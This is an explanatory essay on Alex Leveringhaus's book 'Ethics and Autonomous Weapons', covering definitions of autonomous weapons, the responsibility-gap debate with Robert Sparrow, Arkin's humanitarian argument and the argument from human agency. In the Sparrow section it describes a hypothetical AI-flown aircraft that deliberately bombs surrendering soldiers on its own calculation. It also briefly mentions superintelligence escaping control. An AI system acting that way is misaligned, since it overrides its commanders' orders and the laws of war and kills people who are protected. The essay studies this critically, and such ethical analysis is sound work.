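# Alex Leveringhaus's "Ethics and Autonomous Weapons" (2016): Arguments and Reception

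## What is the book about, and what does it count as an autonomous weapon?

*Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) is a short book by the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus about weapons that can find and attack a target without further human help once someone has programmed them. Leveringhaus asks what such weapons are, whether anyone can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths they cause, and whether it matters morally that a machine rather than a person does the killing. The book is 131 pages long and belongs to the Palgrave Pivot series. The electronic edition came out on 18 May 2016. The publisher's listing dates the hardback to January 2015, but this must be an error, because the notes to the first chapter cite a document that Leveringhaus consulted in September 2015. He was then a researcher at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, with a doctorate from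 the London School of Economics. According to his University of Surrey profile, *Dr Alex Leveringhaus*, he moved there in January 2018 after a period at Manchester.

The book joined a debate among diplomats about autonomous weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report on what he called lethal autonomous robots. He asked for a moratorium on development rather than a ban, so that governments could first settle some open questions, including how to define the weapons. Delegates at United Nations talks in Geneva discussed a possible ban in 2014 and again in 2015. Leveringhaus starts from the missing definition, because it is hard to ban a weapon without knowing what it is. He observes that most people know what a landmine is and can tell a fighter jet from an airliner, but don't have a similarly clear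 idea of an autonomous weapon, and that even campaigners for a ban admit that some of the systems they fear do not exist yet.

The book addresses that question in five chapters. The first introduces the debate, the ethics of war and the morality of weapons research, and the second discusses how to define an autonomous weapon. Leveringhaus weighs the humanitarian case for these weapons in chapter 3, along with the charge that they leave no one responsible. Chapter 4 presents his own objection, the argument from human agency, and the brief conclusion discusses regulation.

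Leveringhaus also discussed autonomous weapons elsewhere, though not always in the same terms. Leveringhaus (2013), in the breezy online essay *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, mocked the alarm over these weapons. The companion article, *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016), covers both the definition and the argument from human agency. It went online in March, two months before the book, and the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* printed it in 2018. Leveringhaus (2022) returned to the subject in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook, with more doubt about the philosophical objections, including his own, and more concern about accidents.

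Leveringhaus leaves out two subjects that a reader might expect, cyber weapons and superintelligence. He excludes cyber weapons, such as programs that copy themselves between computers, because philosophers have yet to work out in what sense cyberspace is a military domain, and because rules made for land, sea and air may not apply there. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is more intelligent than its makers. He reasons that if it escaped control, humanity would have more serious worries than autonomous weapons, and if people could harness it, it might remove some of the causes of war. Either way, people would have to rethink the rules from scratch, so the hypothesis is little help with weapons that engineers are building now. In his review for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, Phelps approved of limiting the book to technologies close to fruition.

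### The ethics of war in brief

Leveringhaus judges autonomous weapons by just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when war is justified and how belligerents may fight it. Phelps warns that the book suits readers who already have a working knowledge of the theory. The 2022 handbook chapter briefly explains the theory, relying on Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer separates *jus ad bellum*, the rules on resorting to war, from *jus in bello*, the rules on conduct in war. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about conduct in war.

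The central rule of conduct in war is distinction, which allows a belligerent to attack combatants intentionally but not civilians. Some philosophers want to replace this division with another, and Leveringhaus keeps it in 2022 mainly because everyone recognises it. Civilians have no such immunity from harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Leveringhaus gives the example of Tim, who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender, and Tom, who bombs a munitions factory knowing that some people living nearby will die. Tim's plan depends on the deaths, whereas Tom could destroy the factory just as well if nobody lived there. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes between intended and foreseen harm in this way. On Walzer's version of it, Tom's attack is permissible if he takes due care and the harm is proportionate, meaning not excessive relative to the good he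 achieves. Just war theorists have given less attention to harm that nobody intended or foresaw, as in an accident, though it raises questions of negligence and recklessness, and a machine that behaves unpredictably can be expected to cause a good deal of it.

### From weapon to autonomous weapon

In the handbook chapter, Leveringhaus defines a weapon as something designed specifically to inflict harm on another party. A butter knife is not a weapon, because although one can stab a person with it, nobody designed it for that. His second chapter, *Autonomous Weaponry* (2016), relies on the same two notions of design and harm, and a note defends them against an objection. The maker of a machine gun could say that its function is only to disable the enemy and that death is a side effect, since if a dead opponent came back to life after the war, the soldier who shot him would have lost nothing.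 Leveringhaus replies that harming the opponent is usually the means of disabling him. Even in the resurrection case, the shooter benefits from the harm for a while, whereas nobody benefits from a true side effect. Leveringhaus wants to stop weapons designers from using the doctrine of double effect as an excuse.

The book moves from weapons in general to autonomous ones by starting with drones. People often call drones "unmanned", but Leveringhaus prefers "uninhabited" because a person still flies them by remote control. Autonomous weapons bring warfare closer to being truly unmanned, and he uses three categories from the US military to measure how close. With an in-the-loop system, the operator makes every decision. An on-the-loop system runs by itself after programming, but an operator stands by and can override it. An out-of-the-loop system runs after programming with no operator standing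 by.

In the book, Leveringhaus counts both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems as autonomous. He lists three basic features they share: they are uninhabited, they must be programmed in advance, and they can then carry out "more or less complex military acts" without further help from an operator. By 2022, in the handbook chapter, he had narrowed the term to out-of-the-loop systems. The difference matters when comparing the two texts, because an objection to unsupervised weapons does not automatically apply to supervised ones.

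These features also fit many machines that engineers would call automated rather than autonomous. In the handbook chapter, Leveringhaus refers back to the book on this point and admits that the literature is unclear about the boundary, which may be fluid. His rule of thumb is that autonomous systems are more flexible. They adapt more to their surroundings, may learn from experience, and have more leeway in how they carry out instructions, which makes them harder to predict. These traits don't make them autonomous in the moral philosopher's sense of acting for their own reasons.

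### Who decides what may be attacked?

Much of the public unease about these weapons comes from the idea that a machine will decide who dies. According to a review in Pakistan Today, Leveringhaus distinguishes two things this could mean. In the Generating Model, future machines might themselves decide that someone or something is a legitimate target. In the Execution Model, a person makes that decision and writes the criteria into the machine's orders, and the machine then searches for targets that meet them and attacks.

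The 2022 chapter gives the example of a machine sent to destroy enemy tanks. Under the Execution Model, officers judge that the enemy's tanks in some area are legitimate targets, and a programmer turns that judgement into a description that sensors can match. The machine searches until something matches, then fires. It will not attack a bridge, because a bridge does not match the description, but nobody can say beforehand which tank it will hit, or when and where. Under the Generating Model, the machine would have a looser task, such as halting an armoured advance. It would have to determine for itself that the tanks and the fuel lorry behind them are legitimate targets, and that a farmer's tractor stuck in the same column is not.

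Leveringhaus holds that the Execution Model is the right way to think of these weapons. In the companion article, he calls killer robots "executors" of decisions their human programmers have made. One of his reasons is technical. According to the *Pakistan Today* review, he says in the book that the rule of distinction is a major obstacle to the Generating Model, because a child with a toy gun may look very much like an armed combatant to a machine. In the 2013 essay, he also argued that soldiers act under orders and do not pick their own targets, and that an army that let machines decide whom to kill would in effect abolish itself.

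That second argument is too hasty. An infantryman under orders still has to judge, many times a day, whether a person in a doorway is a fighter. Armies delegate such judgements to soldiers and still function, and they might delegate some of them to machines. It is more plausible that no army would let machines choose what the war is fought against.

The handbook chapter handles this better by separating the programmer's *macro-choice* of a category of targets from the machine's *micro-choice* of one target within it. The division works well for tanks, because a tank has a fairly distinctive shape and signature. But "enemy combatant" is a moral and legal standing, and a machine programmed to attack enemy combatants would have to judge who has that standing, which the Execution Model reserves for people. So the model works reliably only where a sensor can recognise the category. Leveringhaus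 seems to have seen the difficulty, since the same review reports him conceding that the Execution Model, too, faces serious problems when the machine must identify its target.

### Sparrow's challenge

If these machines only carry out human decisions, one may wonder why philosophers should study them. Robert Sparrow raises this challenge in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on robot war crimes that made the "responsibility gap" (a wrongful death for which no one can fairly be held responsible) a standard topic. He notes that people often call a weapon autonomous when it is merely "fire and forget", able to steer itself or pursue a target to some limited extent. Such weapons, he says, raise no ethical questions beyond those that other modern long-range weapons raise. He is interested in a future machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and values. On Leveringhaus's reading, this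 means that either the machine's agency comes near to a human being's or there is nothing new to discuss.

Leveringhaus partly agrees. He accepts that autonomous weapons lie on a continuum with existing precision-guided weapons and are not unprecedented, although he expects their capacities to go beyond what is now possible. Sparrow's own survey of the field supports the idea of a continuum. It includes the BAT, a munition that homed in on tanks by their sound, and LOCAAS, a planned American munition that was to search 33 square miles, identify its targets and choose among three warhead configurations.

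Leveringhaus denies that weapons without human-like agency are philosophically dull. His first reason in the book is that philosophers have written a great deal about war in recent decades, but proportionately less about the moral effects of its computerisation. This is a rather weak answer to Sparrow, because a neglected subject may still contain nothing new. Sparrow himself supplies a stronger one when he writes that unpredictable behaviour is "in itself enough" to raise difficult ethical questions. He has in mind machines with beliefs and desires of a sort, but a machine needs neither to be unpredictable, and the tank-hunter above is unpredictable within its category. This leaves room for Leveringhaus's subject, which he places between the guided missile and the artificial person. The argument from human agency also belongs there, since it concerns what happens when a person is no longer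 present at the point of killing, however simple the machine that takes over.

Although autonomous weapons are on a continuum with precision weapons, Leveringhaus argues in a later chapter, summarised by the University of Surrey, that the two are not on a par and that autonomous weapons are morally problematic for that reason.

### Missile defences, landmines and the United Nations' wording

Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, is a hard case that Leveringhaus raises himself. In the book he calls such systems heavily automated and says that they already perform complex tasks without direct guidance and break no law on targeting. On that description, Iron Dome has all three basic features. His 2013 essay suggests a different verdict. There he divides a machine's work into sensing, analysing, deciding and acting, and says that missile defences have traditionally done only the sensing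 and acting by themselves. Whether Iron Dome is autonomous is best judged by how its crew runs it. It is in the loop and not autonomous if people approve each launch, but on the loop and autonomous by the book's definition if it fires unless someone stops it. Calling it "automated" then means only that it has little flexibility.

Landmines are easier to classify. In 2013 Leveringhaus accepted that a mine could be seen as an autonomous weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it without an operator present, but he distinguished it as a merely mechanical device. The features the book uses to define autonomous weapons exclude mines more clearly, because nobody programs an ordinary mine with a mission and exploding underfoot is hardly a complex military act. In 2022 he uses mines only as an analogy for weapons that stay dangerous after a war because nobody can switch them off.

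Governments have also written their own definitions. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that official definitions focus on different aspects of these weapons, and argued that this hinders agreement. Definitions have since converged somewhat. In December 2025, the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, provisionally agreed on a wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations committee. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) had called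 the draft report's definition workable and urged states not to weaken it.

The December wording is close to the book's. Neither definition requires human-like agency, so both leave out the machines that Sparrow found most interesting. The experts add that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, which matches the Execution Model. They also ask states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon built to the Generating Model would have trouble meeting that condition.

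The definitions differ in borderline cases. The experts do not require the weapon to be uninhabited, so their definition would cover a gun on a crewed warship that found and shot down missiles by itself, but it is debatable whether that gun has the book's first feature. The experts also do not mention operators on stand-by. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, quoted by Heller (2023) in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, counts operator-supervised systems as autonomous, as Leveringhaus did in 2016 but no longer did in 2022. Missile defences that choose and engage their own targets would also meet the experts' description, unless states use the clause that lets them exclude certain types later. That exclusion would be substantial, since Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper, notes that militaries have so far used autonomous targeting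 mainly against objects such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians.

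## Can autonomous weapons obey the rules of war, and who answers when they do not?

The main moral argument for autonomous weapons is humanitarian. Soldiers sometimes commit war crimes out of fear or anger, which machines do not feel. Leveringhaus discusses this argument in the book's third chapter, and in 2022 he cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech as its source. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin expects robots eventually to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, so that fewer civilians die.

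Part of his evidence is a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone. This is good evidence that anger matters, but weaker evidence about unlawful killing, since the 10% figure covers assaults and property damage.

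Arkin gives several reasons why robots might do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe, which Arkin mentions as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots might also report crimes by the soldiers beside them. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines in the 2006 survey agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

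Leveringhaus replies with the case of Robert Bales, a US Army staff sergeant. According to Pakistan Today, Bales left his camp in Kandahar without permission in 2012, murdered sixteen civilians, nine of them children, and wounded six more. Leveringhaus asks readers to imagine a soldier in the near future who is equally intent on killing civilians. Even if autonomous weapons feel no anger, people will still program them, and an angry soldier could program one to do the killing.

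However, one example does not refute Arkin, who could accept that somebody will misuse a robot and still expect fewer crimes overall. He also wants to build robots whose software keeps them within fixed ethical limits, and such a robot might refuse to carry out a massacre. But it could refuse only if it recognised the victims as civilians, and Arkin counts this among the "daunting problems" that engineers have yet to solve.

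The Bales example is more powerful if we look beyond lone murderers. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including ethnic cleansing and the wish to force a population to comply, and he points out that AI does not think this way. But leaders can adopt these policies calmly, and a robot would carry them out without sharing the motive. Arkin's case is therefore strongest for an army that wants to obey the law but whose soldiers break it under stress.

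In 2022, Leveringhaus added that machines will not replace soldiers in operations where someone has to tell fighters from civilians, so soldiers will have as many opportunities for error and crime there as before. He also argued that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than any single soldier.

### Recognising a tank and recognising a civilian

Even an operator with good intentions needs a machine that can follow the rules. *Robo-Wars*, a 2014 policy paper by Leveringhaus and Giacca, raises harder cases than the book's example of a child with a toy gun. It asks how a robot would distinguish a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded soldier, whom the law protects, or recognise that someone wants to surrender. In civil wars, civilians often join and leave the fighting. They lose their immunity from attack while they take part and regain it when they stop, so their status can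 change within a day.

Whether someone is a lawful target depends on their role and conduct, which a sensor can only infer from appearances, so better cameras alone would not solve this problem. Samsung's SGR-A1, an armed robot on the border between North and South Korea, can track and identify targets up to 2.5 kilometres away. According to Pakistan Today, Leveringhaus writes that the border robots may be able to tell people from animals and objects, but that the law requires them to tell one kind of person from another.

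Leveringhaus and Giacca also doubt that a programmer could write a formula for proportionality, the limit on unintended harm to civilians. They ask whether a civilian life should count as "1.5 units" and an enemy tank as two, and how the tank's value would change if the army made gains on another front. Officers get these judgements wrong too, and Leveringhaus and Giacca accept fallible human judgement as the standard a machine has to beat. They leave it to defenders of autonomous weapons to show that a machine could.

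Both difficulties are most serious under the Generating Model, because the machine itself decides what is a legitimate target and would have to classify the people it met and weigh the harm to bystanders. Under the Execution Model, an officer can make these judgements before launch and choose a target that a sensor can recognise. This helps a good deal with distinction if the target is a radar station, but less with proportionality, because the judgement can go out of date. An officer may approve an attack on a fuel depot at dawn, and by noon a column of refugees may have stopped beside it. Leveringhaus and Giacca conclude that such changes call for direct human supervision, and that lawful uses are for now confined mainly to remote places and to fights between machines.

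Recent experience of war does little to remove the doubt about whether machines can judge a person's status, for example in a crowded street. The record that Sari describes consists mostly of attacks on missiles and aircraft, so it is evidence about how machines recognise objects.

Recognising an object is not always enough either. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source in their field of search and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. A missile fired where both are present may destroy the civilian one while working as designed. The article attributes this to the user's negligence and argues that a weapon's reliability always depends on its task, surroundings and users. So a machine's failure to recognise civilians is a reason not to use it near them, but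 not a reason against using it on the open sea. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) likewise grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow's older and better-known objection is about what happens when a machine breaks the rules. He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

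Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that does not care who answers for a death treats its enemies "like vermin", he writes, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also has a practical reason, since nobody can prosecute culprits they cannot identify. Sparrow then considers who might be responsible for the bombing.

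The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

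The commanding officer is a more natural candidate for responsibility. When artillery shells land off target, we blame the officer who ordered the fire, because he accepted that risk. Sparrow agrees that this may be enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he has in mind machines that choose their own targets, and whose orders influence their actions without determining them. The more autonomous the machine, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices.

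The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and that punishment requires suffering we can take seriously. Destroying a robot or giving it electric shocks would count as punishment only if we could feel sympathy for it, and remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so its death would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

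Sparrow compares the robots he fears to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. An army that used such robots would wrong either the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or the officer, if he answers for choices he did not make. Sparrow concludes that using the robots would be unethical.

### Answering for a risk

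Leveringhaus's main reply, made in the book and restated in the handbook chapter, is that this excuses the people who deploy the weapon too easily. The programmer and the commanders above him cannot know what the weapon will do at a particular moment, but they know that it is likely to behave in ways nobody foresaw and that, in the worst case, it may attack the wrong people. If they deploy it anyway, they impose a risk on everyone in the area and are answerable for doing so.

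Suppose that a weapon has a 1% chance of making a wrongful attack each time it encounters a possible target, and that the encounters are independent. Over 100 encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The operator cannot tell when such an attack will happen or who will die, but can foresee this kind of harm. Real errors may not be independent, since one software flaw can cause many of them. The chance of at least one wrongful attack would then be lower, but the attacks would tend to come in clusters, and the average would still be one per 100 encounters.

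This reply is close to the artillery comparison that Sparrow had already considered, and the two philosophers disagree less than it seems. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are only unpredictable, and Leveringhaus has such weapons in mind, ones that carry out a human decision and have no values of their own. The risk reply works well for them, but it does not refute Sparrow's argument about machines that really choose. To refute that argument, one would have to show that no machine could choose without also being responsible for its choice.

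In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard argues that such a machine is an incoherent idea. Either the weapon is a genuine agent, in which case it bears responsibility and may have rights too, or it is a product of human decisions, much like an institution built in hardware. In a blog post based on the article, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he argues that if the weapon is not an agent, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

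Child soldiers are an awkward case for this dilemma because they seem to make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But they help Sparrow less than he thinks, since most of us blame the commander who sends a child into battle all the more because the child cannot bear the blame. Knowingly giving lethal decisions to someone or something that cannot answer for them is itself a serious choice, which supports Leveringhaus's reply even for the machines Sparrow fears.

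Other philosophers have questioned the premise that commanders lack control. Himmelreich (2019) identifies it as the foundation of the whole argument and rejects it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues against it on the grounds that the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and knew that it might make mistakes once it was running. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Responsibility for everything that follows is more doubtful than responsibility for the decision.

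### Is blame for the risk enough?

A survey article, *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign to people and the amount the case seems to call for. On this definition, blaming somebody closes the gap only if the blame is for the right thing and there is enough of it.

When an officer deploys an autonomous weapon recklessly, there is usually enough to hold him responsible for the deaths it causes. If two drivers race through a village and one of them hits a child, we hold that driver responsible for the death as well as the speeding, although both took the same risk. Likewise, an officer who releases an unpredictable weapon in a crowded town is responsible for the people it kills, even if he wished them no harm. His crime resembles manslaughter more than murder. Some mismatch remains in Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, because a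 pilot who did the same thing would have killed them deliberately, whereas the officer was only reckless.

Blame is harder to assign when the deployment was reasonable. Suppose the officer tested the weapon, chose a remote area and had a good military reason, but the weapon killed a shepherd anyway. The officer took a justified risk, so he does not deserve blame for taking it, and neither does anyone else. Leveringhaus's reply does not identify a culprit in this case, although the officer may owe the family an explanation and an apology.

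Whether this matters depends on how much responsibility a just war requires. Simpson and Müller (2016) ask what level of failure we should tolerate in a weapon, as we might with other engineered products. They argue that some malfunctions in the use of lethal force could be permissible, provided the risk was one that people could permissibly impose. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that we do not assume someone is responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how risks are distributed.

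Sparrow allows for accidents in war. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. This is a sensible standard, and it makes much of the dispute depend on how often these weapons kill the wrong people. If that happens rarely when armies use them carefully, the deaths are accidents like others in war. If it happens regularly even with careful use, those who keep using the weapons are no longer being careful and are to blame. The risk reply therefore closes most of the responsibility gap, though it does not show that somebody is to blame for each wrongful killing.

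An army might try to close the rest of the gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer, because the officer has volunteered. But accepting punishment for an act does not make a person guilty of it, and the victims' relatives might reasonably feel they had been given a scapegoat.

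### Supervision, liable targets and compensation

The handbook chapter adds three more replies. The first is that responsibility can look forward as well as back. Someone may have the job of supervising a machine even if no one is to blame for what it has already done, so a gap in blame may not be a complete responsibility gap. Leveringhaus admits that this reply suits on-the-loop weapons better. It therefore doesn't help much with autonomous weapons, which the chapter defines as out-of-the-loop. Forward-looking responsibility can also have gaps. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes one that arises when no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An unsupervised weapon out of radio contact could easily create that situation.

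He next challenges Sparrow's starting premise that every killing in war needs a responsible killer. Some moral philosophers hold that whether a killing is permissible depends mainly on the killer's intentions. Others hold that it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by being responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, an agent that cannot bear responsibility may still permissibly kill a liable target. This is a fair answer to Sparrow's premise, but it does not address the killing of civilians and surrendering soldiers, who are not liable to attack and whose deaths make the responsibility gap troubling.

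Finally, Leveringhaus points out that the parties to a war are usually states, which can pay for the damage. He again cites the case of Bales, in which the United States compensated the victims' families although Bales had acted on his own and outside the chain of command. Families can receive compensation without anyone having to prove what an individual intended. But compensation is different from blame, because a state can pay for a death without admitting that anyone did wrong.

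The law seems to favour this last reply over blaming individuals. Cantrell's master's thesis, *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), defends blaming commanders by citing the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general convicted after the Second World War for failing to control troops who committed atrocities. Cantrell argues that soldiers are unpredictable too, and we still hold their commanders responsible. But a machine, unlike Yamashita's soldiers, cannot form the intent to commit a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also warns that knowing what a system can do does not necessarily mean a commander "should have known" what it would do, which is the standard in the statute of the International Criminal Court. A machine may act so fast that the commander has no warning before the harm occurs. The paper finds it easier to hold the state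 responsible through its decision to authorise the weapon, but adds that a state can keep all the relevant evidence from its own public.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This does not settle which humans are responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in responsibility results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. If so, armies can prevent many gaps by deciding before deployment who will answer for a weapon and by keeping records of what it does. Leveringhaus and Giacca recommended both in 2014, suggesting "black boxes" like those in aircraft for the records.

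Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, also relies on the collective responsibility of the people involved, rather than looking only for a single guilty officer. He still wants to prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons and would allow some on-the-loop ones only under restrictive conditions. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, disputes that armies must never use a weapon fully autonomously if they are to keep control of it. He argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems as extensions of their own will.

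## Why does the book object to machines killing people, and does the argument work?

In chapter 4 of the book, Leveringhaus presents the argument from human agency. He supposes for the sake of argument that a weapon can reliably tell combatants from civilians. In the 2022 handbook chapter, Leveringhaus calls this an idealisation that may not match the weapons armies actually develop, but it lets him ask whether anything would be wrong with a machine that made no mistakes. The argument goes roughly like this:

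1. An autonomous weapon complies with every rule of war and attacks only people whom soldiers may lawfully kill.
2. A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy can still refuse, for instance out of pity or mercy.
3. This freedom to refuse is morally valuable, even if the enemy has no right to mercy.
4. A machine has no such freedom. Once it has found a target that fits its instructions, it attacks.
5. If no operator is standing by, nobody else can call off the attack either.
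6. So an army that replaces the soldier with the machine loses something of moral value.

In Leveringhaus's terms, the machine has artificial agency because it acts on and changes its surroundings. But it cannot refuse an order, which is the part of human agency that matters to him. He notes that soldiers have often held their fire despite their orders.

Step 5 narrows the argument. A supervisor who can override the weapon can still show mercy, so the objection applies fully only to out-of-the-loop weapons. It doesn't apply to a system that shoots down missiles, because there is nobody in a missile to spare. A weapon that hunts tanks is an intermediate case, because there are people inside the tank, but a soldier attacking it would seldom see them either.

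### Orwell and the man holding up his trousers

George Orwell described a refusal of this kind in his recollections of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier, probably carrying a message to an officer, climbed out of his trench and ran along the parapet in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", and this man was visibly a fellow creature. Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) uses it to explain what autonomous weapons would take away.

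An autonomous gun in Orwell's place, programmed to fire at enemy soldiers along that stretch of trench, would fire at the man. It would probably kill him, since it would be a better shot than Orwell, and it would break no rule. The officer who programmed it might be as kind as Orwell, but he would have made his decision before the man appeared, without seeing him holding up his trousers.

The argument from human agency helps with a difficulty that Shany and Shereshevsky find in other arguments for human control. It is not obvious how a programmer's lawful decision that a machine should kill enemy soldiers differs morally from a soldier's decision to shoot one. On the human agency argument, the difference is that a soldier can take pity on the enemy he sees and choose not to shoot. The programmer can decide not to send the machine, but he cannot take pity on the people it would kill because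 he has not yet seen them.

### Mercy, rights and dignity

In a passage of the companion article that Cantrell quotes, Leveringhaus accepts that a legitimate target has no claim on the attacking soldiers not to kill him, so he does not claim that the gun wrongs the man it kills. But he adds in 2022 that rights "do not always tell the whole moral story". Soldiers are liable to attack simply because they are soldiers, and many die because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. It can be better to spare such a person even when killing him is permissible. Similarly, a creditor may have the right to collect a debt from a poor family and still do better to forgive it. If a bank replaced all its staff with a system that could never forgive a debt, it would violate nobody's rights, but something valuable would be lost.

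Walzer explains the refusals differently. He agrees that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill a man holding up his trousers, but he connects Orwell's reluctance with the idea that the man has a right to life. Orwell's story therefore fits an argument about rights at least as well as it fits Leveringhaus's.

According to the dignity objection, being killed by a machine's choice violates the victim's human dignity. Sharkey (2018) examines objections of this kind and other philosophers' criticisms of them. One common version is that a machine cannot understand or value the life it takes.

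In 2022, Leveringhaus rejected the dignity objection. He argues that a person decides to attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only selects which one to kill. Killing in war is often just as arbitrary. When a gunner fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, we may never know why it killed one man and not the man beside him, and this does not seem to violate the dead man's dignity. A critic might answer that the gunner at least values his own life and knows what his shell can do. Leveringhaus replies that NATO's pilots in the Kosovo war, who flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, are unlikely to have been thinking mainly about the value of human life. He argues that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

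The reply is weaker if dignity requires only that the killer be *able* to value life, whether or not he thinks about it at the time, because a distracted pilot still has that ability and a machine does not.

The two objections also differ in strength. Someone who thinks that killing by machine violates human dignity will usually refuse to accept that violation even to save more lives. Leveringhaus's argument allows such trade-offs because it describes a loss rather than a violation. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, interprets dignity-based arguments as claims about moral rights that combatants might have beyond their legal rights. Leveringhaus could agree that combatants have no right to mercy, since his argument requires only that mercy be possible.

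Cantrell nevertheless takes the argument to be about dignity, with killing respecting the enemy's dignity only if a human being makes the final decision. He replies that few deaths in war are dignified, and quotes Paul Scharre's examples, such as drowning in a sinking ship. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being killed by a soldier is a better death than being killed by a robot, but it doesn't address Leveringhaus's point that the soldier might not have fired. Cantrell's reading is understandable, though, because in the article Leveringhaus calls the enemy "a fellow human being with one life to live".

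Cantrell also attributes to Leveringhaus the worry that machines upset the moral equality of soldiers. Moral equality is Walzer's idea that soldiers on both sides are equally entitled to kill the enemy and defend themselves, whichever side's cause is just. A machine has no life to defend, so it has no such entitlement. But the Kosovo example counts against this worry too, because it is hard to see high-altitude bombing as self-defence against the people below.

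### Have bombs and artillery already removed mercy?

Unlike Orwell, who could see the man he spared, many people who kill in modern war cannot see their targets. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* whether the moral concerns about autonomous weapons are distinct from those about long-distance weapons that people guide. If they are not, the argument from human agency may also apply to long-distance weapons already in use.

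Leveringhaus answers that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely once it is deployed. But somebody has to launch the autonomous weapon too, and that person can refuse. The difference must lie in what happens between the decision and the death. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb takes about half a minute to fall 15,000 feet, and the pilot knows what it is meant to hit. An autonomous weapon may search for hours and then kill someone its operator knew nothing about. A cruise missile may also fly for a long time, but somebody has usually chosen its particular target. So replacing a bomber crew with an autonomous weapon does remove some human agency, though less than replacing an infantryman who can see the enemy's face.

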